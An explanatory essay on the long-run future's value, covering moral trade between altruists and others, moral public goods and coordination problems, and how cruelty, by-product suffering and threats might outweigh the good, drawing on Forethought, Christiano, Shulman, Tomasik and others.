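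Altruists with a small share of resources might still be able to create most of the long-run future's value through trade. They could offer their 1% of the Milky Way in exchange for everyone else's claims to the distant galaxies, and people who never expected to leave the Milky Way might gladly accept. But the majority could also demand more in return, and Ord points out that a negotiation can fail to capture a considerable part of the possible gain.

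This deal is possible because the two groups have different attitudes to location. Different attitudes to time could also allow trade. Someone who wants to help people alive today might give up a large claim on the distant future for a small amount now, and a patient altruist would gladly make that trade. People may also want different kinds of resources. Some might want rocky planets to live on, or beautiful regions of space to preserve, while an altruist who planned to run digital minds could use almost any star.

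Attitudes to risk matter because even a very advanced society might be unable to tell whether aliens had already settled a distant galaxy. Someone content with a single star would rather have one for certain than a 10% chance of a hundred. A total utilitarian who owned a nearby star would swap it for that chance, since she would get ten stars on average.

Forethought expects advanced AI to remove some of today's obstacles to moral trade by enforcing contracts and finding deals that people would otherwise miss. It is mostly thinking of bargaining before widespread space settlement, when people would trade claims to resources nobody had reached yet.

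*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) argues that some deals may be possible only before the parties know who will come out ahead. Two great powers that don't know which of them will come to dominate could both gain by promising to share, but once one dominates, it would have no reason to make that promise. People could sign away enormous resources before they understood what they were doing, so finm suggests limiting the fraction of future resources that anyone can stake. Such deals would also need new means of enforcement, because common-law courts typically don't enforce contracts over future income.

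### When both sides want as much as possible

The galaxy deal works because the majority's wants are satiable. If both sides have linear preferences, every galaxy that one side gives up is a serious loss to it. They can still gain by finding a use of resources that suits them both. For example, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom might create beings who are very blissful and very wise. But Forethought points out that two equal parties can at most double what they get, because at best all of the resources are used as well, by each party's standards, as it would have used its own half. A hundredfold gain would require a use of resources that is nearly ideal under 100 different value systems, which probably doesn't exist.

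People with similar values may find it especially hard to trade with each other. Forethought gives the example of two people who both care about worship but worship different gods. No act of worship can satisfy both, but either person could probably make a good deal with an environmentalist. Two hedonists who disagree about which experience is best could have the same problem. Altruists might therefore gain more from trading with people who care about something else entirely than from trading with each other.

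How much altruists can gain from the galaxy deal depends on how many other people want the distant galaxies. Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in *N* has altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, altruists make up about 10 in *N* of the people with roughly linear preferences of any kind. The figure would be exact if all altruists had linear preferences and a tenth of the whole population did.

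Suppose that 1% of people are altruists, everyone is equally rich, and people with satiable wants sell their claims cheaply. By this guess, altruists end up with about 10% of the distant galaxies. They then produce most of the value if their efficiency ratio is above 9, whereas with only their original 1% it would have to be above 99. If the ratio is 1,000, trade raises the value of the future from about 11 to about 101, which is roughly a tenth of the best possible. That matches the tenfold loss Christiano expected if people bargained successfully.

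The guess is based on the observation that few people today have values on a cosmic scale, and that those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. This could change if reflection leads more people to linear views, or if great wealth satisfies people's ordinary wants and leaves only their linear ones, including selfish ones. If half of all people had linear preferences, altruists who started with 1% would end up with only 2%. Altruists might therefore get better terms by bargaining early. Someone who mainly wants comfort today might agree to a trade that gives her a comfortable life, but once she had that life she might want galaxies. Altruists who disagreed with one another would also have to divide whatever they got.

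### The nobles and the peasants

People with linear preferences can also gain if there is something they all want at least a little. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons but none values enough to pay for alone. *Moral public goods* (Christiano, 2020) illustrates this with a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants, and well-being is logarithmic in income, so a coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble. But each noble cares about herself as much as about all the peasants put together, so she cares about any one peasant only a millionth as much. She therefore values a coin given to a peasant at 10,000/1,000,000, or a hundredth, of a coin she keeps, and gives nothing.

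Now suppose the nobles can vote for a tap that all of them pay. Each coin a noble pays in tax sends a thousand coins to the peasants, which she values as much as ten of her own, so she votes for it. The advantage shrinks as the peasants grow richer and the nobles grow poorer. With these numbers, the nobles would prefer a 45% tax, which leaves the two groups with equal total incomes.

Forethought traces the idea in Christiano's post to Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that he benefited equally from poverty relief whoever paid for it, and that people might all be willing to contribute if everyone else did.

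If the very rich resemble Christiano's nobles, their small donations are poor evidence of how much they would agree to pay together. One of his readers doubted that people think about poverty this way, since governments have worked together on pollution and arms control but have tried much less to coordinate foreign aid. Christiano's argument also implies that large countries would give a bigger share of their income than small ones, because each vote for aid there moves more money. Yet small countries such as Norway and Luxembourg have some of the most generous governments. Christiano agreed that Americans don't want to spend very much on aid, but replied that international coordination is generally weak, so its weakness on aid shows little about what people want.

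### Ten billion people and one shared good

Forethought applied the idea to the long-run future in February 2026. In its example, a million people each own one galaxy. Each owner values copies of herself a thousand times as much as flourishing strangers, and values copies of the other owners hardly at all. Without an agreement, each owner fills her galaxy with copies of herself. If they all agree to create flourishing strangers instead, each owner gets a million galaxies of something she values a thousandth as much, so the result is a thousand times better by her standard.

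A more detailed example shows how many people such an agreement needs. Ten billion people have $100 trillion between them, or $10,000 each. They can spend it on basics such as food and shelter, on private projects such as copies of themselves, or on a shared good that everyone values. Each person wants to maximise

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

where *x* is what she spends on her own basics, *y* is what she spends on her private projects, and *g* is what everyone together spends on the shared good.

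A dollar spent on private projects adds 0.025 to a person's utility, while a dollar spent on the shared good adds only five trillionths, so nobody pays for the shared good if people decide separately. For someone who spends *x* dollars on basics, an extra dollar of basics adds 1/(2√*x*), which falls to 0.025 when *x* is $400. Each person therefore spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on private projects. Across ten billion people, that is $4 trillion on basics and $96 trillion on private projects.

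If people can agree that all of them will pay, each dollar a person contributes comes with a dollar from everyone else. Together, these dollars put $10 billion into the shared good and add 10¹⁰ × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05, to her utility. That is twice what a dollar of private projects adds, so she spends nothing on private projects. She also cuts her spending on basics, *x*, to $100, because each dollar beyond that would add less than 0.05, and puts the other $9,900 into the shared good. In total, people spend $1 trillion on basics and $99 trillion on the shared good.

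| Who decides | Basics | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler who owns everything | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Each person's utility rises from 260 to 505, so everyone is nearly twice as well off by her own standard.

With *N* people, a coordinated dollar adds *N* × 5 × 10⁻¹² to each contributor's utility. This exceeds the 0.025 from private projects only if *N* is greater than 5 billion, because each person values a dollar of private projects 5 billion times as much as a dollar of the shared good. Since the preferences are linear, spending on the shared good would jump from nothing in a society of 4.9 billion people to nearly everything in one of 5.1 billion.

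Forethought doesn't know what the real ratio would be, but considers a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and as high as a few billion somewhat plausible. If people valued private projects only a few thousand times as much, a few thousand people would be enough.

### Weak altruism in everyone

In this example, people use none of their resources for altruistic ends before the agreement and 99% afterwards, although nobody has become more altruistic. The altruistic share therefore depends on institutions as well as preferences.

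Suppose instead that only 1% of these people cared about the shared good, but cared so much that they spent everything on it. They would contribute at most $1 trillion. Everyone else's weak concern would fund 99 times as much once they could coordinate. If the shared good is what an altruist would choose and the efficiency ratio is 1,000, the future is worth about 990 with the agreement and 11 with only the devoted minority. Christiano's broader point, that most of the value will come from people trying to do good, would then depend little on a high efficiency ratio. But the good would come mainly from ordinary people who were slightly altruistic, and a dedicated minority would add little.

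Strengthening people's altruism would also add little in this example. If everyone cared twice as much about the shared good, spending on it would rise only from $99 trillion to $99.75 trillion, though it would fall to zero if they cared less than half as much as they do. For a group well above that threshold, Forethought suggests that the content of people's shared goals may matter more than how strongly they hold them.

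### Getting people to pay

Everyone in the example prefers the agreement to no agreement, but each person would like it even better if the others paid and she didn't. If she secretly kept her $10,000 while everyone else contributed, her utility would be about 755 instead of 505. This free-rider problem is the main reason to doubt that people would fund the shared good voluntarily.

Forethought at first hoped that advanced AI would solve the problem by making contracts cheap and reliable. An assurance contract, for example, binds its signers only if enough people sign. But if everyone must sign, one stubborn or confused person can block the contract, and if only 90% must sign, each person hopes the others will reach 90% without her.

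Forethought modelled a contract offered to 1,000 people, in which each signer pays $1 if at least 90% sign. Each person values a dollar spent on the shared good at 1% of a dollar spent on their own projects, so success is worth $9 to each of them. In the equilibrium Forethought calculates, the contract still succeeds only about a third of the time. With 100 million people and a valuation of 0.001%, success would be worth $900 to each person, yet it would almost never happen. Forethought gives the chance as 0.001%, although its equation implies about 0.1%. In the example with ten billion people, success would be worth only $1.80 to each person for each dollar they paid, and the chance would be practically zero.

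People might even alter their own minds to avoid paying. If a contract asks only those who care about the shared good to pay, each of them has an incentive to make themselves stop caring. Social norms can discourage free-riding in a community of hundreds or thousands, but probably not in a group of billions. Forethought concludes that the best approach at present is a government that can tax people and spend the money on public goods, but it is still interested in voluntary methods, particularly ones with several rounds, in which people can see who has already contributed.

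Coordination would achieve nothing if people devoted a fixed fraction of their resources to moral causes regardless of how much good the money did. If everyone gave 1%, for example, the altruistic share would be 1% with or without coordination. Many people seem to behave this way today, since they rarely give much more after learning that some charities are far more effective than they thought. Forethought shows that this behavior could result from a bargain between a person's selfish and moral parts, if the benefit each part gets from its own spending follows the same kind of formula. Such a person would care about her own contribution and not about the total, so she wouldn't give more even if ten billion others matched her contribution.

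### What people would agree to fund

A society could also coordinate to fund something worthless or harmful. Forethought mentions vast nature preserves, which it thinks have no value, and excessive punishment of wrongdoers, which it thinks is harmful. It would prefer that people spend the money on themselves.

A dedicated minority could lose heavily in such a society. Suppose altruists hold 1% of the resources and have an efficiency ratio of 1,000, and the government taxes everyone at 99% to pay for nature preserves. By the altruists' standard, the value of the future falls from 11 to 0.11, because the tax takes nearly everything they would have spent well. Forethought doesn't expect such losses to outweigh the gains, since most people's values aren't directly opposed. This answers the worry about harmful goals reasonably well, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about worthless goals,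 because people can consider each other's ideals worthless without opposing them.

Even if most people care a little about what is best, they might prefer to fund something narrower. Forethought imagines a nationalist who values benefits to her nation 100 times as much as a good that all ten billion people want. A billion people share her nationalism. She joins them because, by her standard, working with a tenth as many people on something she values 100 times as much is ten times better. Humans might similarly agree to create happy human-like minds, even if other kinds of mind could get much more well-being from the same resources.

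Majorities can also ban what a minority would use its resources for. MacAskill and finm point out that most rich countries have banned MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist could argue are the best goods money can buy. A majority might likewise ban the blissful digital minds that utilitarians wanted to create, even in galaxies that nobody else would ever visit. The galaxy deal would then be worth little to the utilitarians, however many galaxies they received. A government strong enough to make everyone pay for a shared good could also be strong enough to enforce such a ban, so altruists would need protection from the institution that solved the free-rider problem.

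### How widely to spread power

Trade can make sharing power equally better than choosing a ruler at random. Without trade, sharing power does no better on average. But if 1% of people have the right values and trade gives them about 10% of the resources, as Forethought's rough guess implies, sharing power produces roughly ten times as much expected value. Trade can also create opportunities for threats, which could cancel some of this gain.

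Moral public goods give a further reason to spread power widely, as long as people can coordinate. In Forethought's example, a single ruler would spend nothing on the shared good, because nobody would match her contributions. But if people can't coordinate, spreading power can be worse than concentrating it. Suppose each person stops wanting things for herself after $1 million and would spend the rest on the shared good. Ten billion people with $10,000 each would give nothing, while a ruler with all $100 trillion would give away everything except her $1 million. Forethought found that coordination didn't reduce spending on shared goods under any of the preferences it checked, but that spreading power sometimes did. It recommends distributing power widely under one or a few governments that can tax people to pay for the shared goods they vote for.

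A more speculative proposal, evidential cooperation in large worlds, would give even a single ruler partners to cooperate with. The universe may contain enormous numbers of distant beings who make decisions much as she does, though she can never contact or affect them. If she funds a good that they all value, her choice is evidence that they are funding it too. If she makes copies of herself instead, that is evidence that they are copying themselves, and their copies are worth nothing to her. The number of beings who share her wider values may be vastly larger than the number who share her private ones, so even a slight concern for the shared good could lead her to spend everything on it. She also couldn't expect to free-ride, because keeping her money would be evidence that the others were keeping theirs. Forethought thinks this could be a very powerful way to fund moral public goods, though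 its researchers disagree about how large the effect would be. The proposal depends on evidential decision theory, under which the best act is the one that gives the best evidence of a good outcome, whether or not it causes that outcome. Under the rival causal decision theory, only the effects of her choice matter, and since she can't affect what the distant beings do, their choices give her no reason to contribute.

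## When harm outweighs the good

Groups with different values can gain a great deal from trade, but some of them may want things that others consider terrible. So far, almost all spending in the model has had positive value. If a small group can create most of the good because each unit of its resources achieves so much, an even smaller group might do as much harm.

### Adding harm to the model

Suppose society has one unit of resources. Altruists hold 1% of it and produce 1,000 units of value with each unit they spend, for a total of +10. Another group holds 0.1% and causes so much suffering that each unit it spends is worth −10,000, for a total of −10. Everyone else holds the remaining 98.9% and produces one unit of value per unit spent, which adds 0.989. The contributions of the two small groups cancel out, so the future is worth about as much as if neither group had existed.

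"Share of the value" stops making sense here. Altruists produce 10 units and the total is 0.989, so their share would be 1,011%. If the harmful group held 0.11% of the resources instead of 0.1%, the total would be slightly below zero and the altruists' share would be about −90,000%, although they would be doing exactly as much good as before. It is better to compare the size of the contributions directly. If a fraction *h* of all resources causes harm, and each unit of it does *d* units of harm, altruists outweigh that harm when

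*ak* > *hd*

If harmful spending does as much harm per unit as altruistic spending does good, the good outweighs the harm when altruists hold more resources than the harmful group. If harmful spending does ten times as much harm per unit, as in the example, altruists need more than ten times the harmful group's resources.

We can still estimate the effect of removing altruists' output or of moving a small share of resources between groups. Without altruists' output, the total would fall from about 1 to about −9. Moving another 1% of all resources from self-interested people to altruists would add about 10 units. Moving the harmful group's 0.1% to self-interested people would also add about 10, so moving a unit of resources away from the harmful group does ten times as much good as moving a unit to altruists.

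### Cruelty and fanaticism

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that people often produce good things because they are good, but rarely produce bad things because they are bad. Factory farming, for example, does enormous harm, but people developed it to get cheap meat, not to make animals suffer.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a similar argument about whoever controls the future. They expect future agents to care about things we value or things we are neutral about, and think it very unlikely that those agents would value exactly what we consider bad. So if future agents are powerful enough to get what they want, they should create more good than bad. One of their rough calculations assumes that future agents will spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic aims as on directly opposed ones. If altruists held 1% of the resources in our model, the harmful group would hold 0.025%.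 At −1,000 per unit, that group would cancel only a fortieth of the good that altruists did, so it would have to do 40 times as much harm per unit to cancel all of it.

This is less reassuring if cruel people are unusually good at gaining power. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann warn that leaders with traits such as sadism and psychopathy could do lasting damage. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would use the whole universe to cause suffering, at −10,000 per unit, and one in 100 is an altruist who would use it to do good, at 1,000 per unit. If a random person took control of everything, the expected harm and the expected good would both be 10 per unit. If cruel people were 20 times as likely as anyone else to win control, they would win about 2% of the time, and the expected harm would be nearly 200 per unit.

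However, even a sadistic ruler might not want unlimited suffering. Dictators often use cruelty to stay in power, and a ruler with no rivals left would need less of it. A wish to humiliate particular enemies could have a limit, as a taste for good food does, and someone who tormented a whole planet would use only a tiny part of the universe. The expected harm reaches 200 only if cruel people want as much suffering as they can get.

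Fanatics are a different problem, because they usually think they are doing good. A person who wants heretics to suffer forever may believe that justice requires it. She wants their suffering for its own sake, but not because it is bad, so she is no exception to MacAskill's generalisation about motives. That generalisation could be true even if some people used vast resources to punish others. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's version does cover her, because it concerns what people want rather than how they justify it, so a popular belief in severe punishment would count against it. The danger also depends on whether fanatical groups spread faster than altruists, as they do in Crawford's main example.

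### Suffering that nobody wants

Self-interested people may cause suffering simply because they don't care enough to avoid it. Brian Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2011) describes several ways this could happen. Settlers might spread wild animals to other planets, where most would die painfully soon after birth, as many do on Earth. Scientists studying evolution might simulate it, creating vast numbers of simulated animals that can feel pain. Advanced AI systems might rely on small learning programs similar enough to our brains' pain systems to suffer while doing useful work.

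Tomasik puts the probability that space settlement would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70%. This estimate counts only suffering, so someone who gave happiness and suffering equal weight could accept it and still expect the future to be good. He doesn't think rescuing wild animals on other planets would change the result much, even if every planet had some. Life on a planet captures a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilisation that used the rest for computing could run far more minds than it rescued. Unless very few of those minds suffered, total suffering would rise.

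By-products matter because self-interested people may control nearly everything. If they hold 99% of the resources, their spending cancels the altruists' total of +10 when each unit of it is worth −10.1, which is only about 1% as bad as a unit of altruistic spending is good. The efficiency ratio is meaningless in this case because self-interested spending has negative value.

It is unclear whether useful minds would have to suffer at all. Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* discusses minds that run on "gradients of bliss", always feeling good and seeking whatever feels even better. It reaches no firm conclusion on whether such minds are possible, and doubts that our successors would care enough to build them. But if painless designs worked as well as painful ones, altruists could develop them and give them away, and others might then use them without caring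 about suffering.

### Paying for suffering with happiness

Shulman was more optimistic. In the comments on his story about the Eudaimonians and the Locusts, a reader worried that people would build private digital utopias whose other inhabitants suffered for their owners' entertainment. Shulman replied that people like to create happiness when it takes few resources, and to make up for apparent wrongs, as when they buy carbon offsets. The suffering would be incidental to the entertainment, so nobody would have designed it to be as intense or efficient as possible. A small amount of hedonium, hardware designed for maximum pleasure, could therefore outweigh a lot of this suffering. If private property survived, a passionate minority could create the hedonium even if most people were indifferent.

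The arithmetic supports his claim if happiness and suffering count equally. The table assumes that each unit of self-interested spending causes one unit of suffering and no happiness, while each unit of altruistic spending produces 1,000 units of happiness. It shows the share of resources that altruists would need to make up for the suffering.

| Weight of suffering relative to happiness | Altruistic share needed |
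|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 50% |

On some views, altruists' share of resources could never be large enough for the good they do to outweigh the harm done with the rest. Shriver (2014), in *The asymmetrical contributions of pleasure and pain to animal welfare*, uses neuroscience to argue that pleasure and pain are different types of experience, not opposite ends of one scale. He concludes that an animal experiment that causes suffering might be justified if it prevents more suffering, but never merely because it increases happiness. By this reasoning, a galaxy of blissful minds would not justify the suffering of simulated animals elsewhere.

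Magnus Vinding defends a similar position in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, the family of views that give special priority to reducing suffering. Vinding argues that suffering is a problem for the being that suffers, whereas nobody needs the happiness of a person who doesn't exist. A being in agony might say that nothing could compensate for its experience. Anyone who judges the overall outcome to be good enough has to overrule that being, while not creating a happy mind overrules nobody. If happiness could always outweigh suffering, it could be right in principle to torture some beings for the pleasure of others.

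A related objection to the total view is the Very Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, a world with a large population of extremely happy people who never suffer could be worse than a second world in which an even larger population does nothing but suffer, as long as the second world also contained enough people whose lives were barely worth living. Giving suffering ten or 100 times as much weight doesn't avoid this conclusion, because the second world could contain ten or 100 times as many people with lives barely worth living. Avoiding it requires a limit on how much suffering mild happiness can outweigh.

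But the view that no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering implies that a universe full of flourishing people would be worse than an empty one if a single person in it suffered extremely. Many people would find this as hard to accept as the Very Repugnant Conclusion. They could reject both by holding that great happiness can outweigh extreme suffering but mild happiness can't, though they would then have to explain where the line between great and mild happiness falls.

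Anyone who rejects offsetting can still want altruists to have resources, because altruists could spend them on preventing harm. Shulman also mentioned "perfect actor" programs, which would enjoy pretending to be in pain for an audience. Tomasik thinks people who want to reduce suffering should let others settle space in exchange for safeguards against suffering. By their standard, altruists could still be the most important group in a future that was bad overall, because it would have been worse without them.

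### The relative cost of pleasure and pain

If people set out to produce suffering or happiness, the balance between them depends partly on which takes fewer resources. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient*, Shulman calls hardware designed for maximum pain "dolorium". By default, he expects dolorium to yield as much pain per unit of energy as hedonium yields pleasure, because both would have similar needs, such as memory and connections to conscious reflection.

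Even if evolution made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, a designer of hedonium wouldn't have to copy that difference. If *H* equals *D*, hedonistic utilitarians can expect a positive total as long as people produce moderately more hedonium than dolorium.

The writer Gwern objected in the comments that pain seems much easier to cause than pleasure. Stimulating a nerve can produce horrific pain, while neuroscientists have found pleasure hard to induce. There are also far more arrangements of matter that would kill an organism than keep it healthy. Shulman answered that evolution wired pain to specific nerves because the body can detect local damage more easily than it can identify most good things. An artificial mind wouldn't need the same wiring.

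Another comment pointed out that a mind might care about the outside world and know the truth about it. Satisfying that mind would require arranging the world as it wished, which could take a lot of work. This is a good reason to doubt that *H* equals *D* if well-being consists of satisfied preferences about the world, but a much weaker one if well-being consists only of pleasure, because a mind could then feel bliss whatever was happening outside.

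Knutsson sees a more basic problem: we can't compare the energy needed to produce a unit of pleasure and a unit of pain without knowing what the units are, just as we can't for fear and pride. One proposal in the literature defines a unit as the smallest difference a person can notice. But hardware that produced as many noticeable differences as possible might not strike us as suffering very badly. Knutsson adds that even if *H* and *D* were equal, hardware that produces pain could be easier or cheaper to build than hardware that produces pleasure. *H* and *D* also measure efficiency rather than intensity, so the worst pain could still be much more intense than the best pleasure.

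The gap could be wider if goodness is complicated. The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks a world of intense but mindless pleasure may be good but not very good, while a world of intense pain is very bad. If a good life requires knowledge, freedom and love as well as pleasure, producing one could take many times the resources needed to produce a terrible life. An altruist who believed this would need far more resources to outweigh a given amount of suffering than one who cared only about pleasure.

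Vinding is also sceptical that future minds will escape the effects of evolution. If very intense suffering helped animals compete, it might help artificial minds compete too. A competitive future could then contain a lot of it, even if designers could make better minds. Shulman's argument about equal efficiency applies to hardware deliberately designed for pleasure or pain, so it offers little reassurance about minds built for other purposes.

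If *D* is ten times *H*, the total from the two groups is positive only if the harmful group has less than a tenth of the altruists' resources. The −10,000 in the first example represents this case. It could equally represent the view that pain matters ten times as much as pleasure, a judgement about value that no discovery about energy use would refute.

### Threats between groups

People with no interest in causing suffering might still threaten to cause it. Ordinary bargaining makes both parties better off, but a threat can leave its target worse off whatever the target does. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. If Alice credibly threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her resources, he can either hand them over or risk the mistreatment. Either way, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved.

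MacAskill and Moorhouse think that executed threats could destroy most of the future's value even if they used only a small fraction of resources. This could happen if bad things matter more than good things of the same size, or if they take far fewer resources to produce. In our model, suppose that trade has raised the altruists' share to 10%, so the future is worth about 101. If executed threats used 1% of all resources and were worth −10,000 per unit, they would cancel nearly all of that value.

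Threats could also do damage even if no one carries them out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that people with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of their resources to people who make them. If altruists gave up half of their 10% share, the value of the future would fall from 101 to about 51.

How bad executed threats are depends on the theory of value. If a ceiling applies to the good minus the bad, a rich civilisation could still come close to it despite a few executed threats, unless bad things weighed very heavily. If good and bad have separate limits of equal size, a large civilisation might reach both and end up with a value of zero or less. On linear views, the loss depends on how many resources go into executing threats and how much harm those resources do.

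MacAskill and Moorhouse say that they haven't studied threats in much depth, and that little public research exists, partly because learning about the subject could make threats more likely. They think it's worth trying hard to prevent threats, even if doing so has some drawbacks, but they aren't sure that groups with different values would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable.

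One commenter on Shulman's essay thought that threats would make the amounts of extreme pleasure and extreme pain correlated. A threat to cause suffering is useful only against someone powerful who cares about suffering, so a future in which hedonists have a lot of influence could contain more of both. If nobody powerful cares about pleasure or pain, people have little reason to produce either in large amounts. Shulman asked whether threats of extreme pain would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure. If promises worked just as well, people who cared about happiness could also benefit from the influence that exposed them to threats.

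### Two assessments of the whole future

Brauner and Grosse-Holz ask whether reducing the risk of human extinction makes the future better in expectation. They first consider what would happen if humanity settled space much as it is now. They think most human lives are probably good, and most lives on factory farms are probably bad. The lives of wild animals are harder to judge, and there are far more of them. They cite estimates of 100 million to 10 billion insects and spiders for every human.

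Brauner and Grosse-Holz's result depends on how much each animal counts. The expected value of settling space is positive if they weight animals by number of neurons, but negative if they use the square root of that number. Suppose a human has a million times as many neurons as an insect. One human counts as much as a million insects by the first method but only a thousand by the second, which makes it much easier for suffering insects to outweigh happy people. Brauner and Grosse-Holz have little confidence in the model's other assumptions either.

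They put more weight on their argument about what future agents will want, and conclude that reducing extinction risk seems positive on most consequentialist views. They don't rely much on the hope that later generations will stop if settling space turns out to be a mistake, because they argue that most of the future's expected harm comes from cases where indifferent or malicious agents are in charge, and that those agents would make worse decisions than we would.

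A 2021 critic of their essay accepts that future people will probably be better informed, but doesn't think this makes the future good overall. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent a large increase in the suffering humans cause would have been badly wrong. Forethought points out that factory farming did not exist in 1900, and puts the number of land animals slaughtered in factory farms by 2025 at over 70 billion. People may find it even harder to sympathise with digital minds than with chickens.

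The critic also thinks a small chance of spreading wild animals could matter a great deal, because a one-in-a-million chance of filling a million planets like Earth with wildlife adds as much expected suffering as Earth's own wildlife. Brauner and Grosse-Holz hope that humans might reduce suffering already elsewhere in the universe, and they calculate this benefit using the 40-to-1 ratio of altruistic to opposed spending. The critic considers 10 to 1 the most optimistic ratio one could justify, and at that ratio people would cause more suffering than they relieved. Neither ratio comes from data, so the result depends heavily on a guess about people's motives.

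The two sides also disagree about what would happen if humans didn't settle space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that aliens, or another species from Earth, might settle it instead and do worse. Tomasik calculates how likely this would have to be for human settlement to reduce suffering. He supposes that settlers with humane values would cause 0.5 units of suffering, and that aliens, or humans who had lost those values, would cause 1. If humans have an even chance of losing them, human settlement causes 0.75 units on average, so it reduces total suffering only if the chance that someone else would otherwise settle the same region is above 75%. He thinks so high a figure would be hard to justify, though he admits that other assumptions could reverse the result.

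Much of this disagreement is about values, so more evidence about the future wouldn't settle it. Someone who thinks great happiness can outweigh extreme suffering could accept most of the critic's predictions and still expect a good future. Someone who disagrees might reject a future even if happy people vastly outnumbered suffering ones. The critic is nonetheless firmly against trying to make extinction more likely, because such attempts would discredit the cause of reducing suffering, betray people with other values and risk catastrophes that left humanity alive but crueller. The critic would rather people with different moral views worked together to improve the lives of future beings. Brauner and Grosse-Holz likewise count greater cooperation and peace among the main benefits of work on extinction risk.
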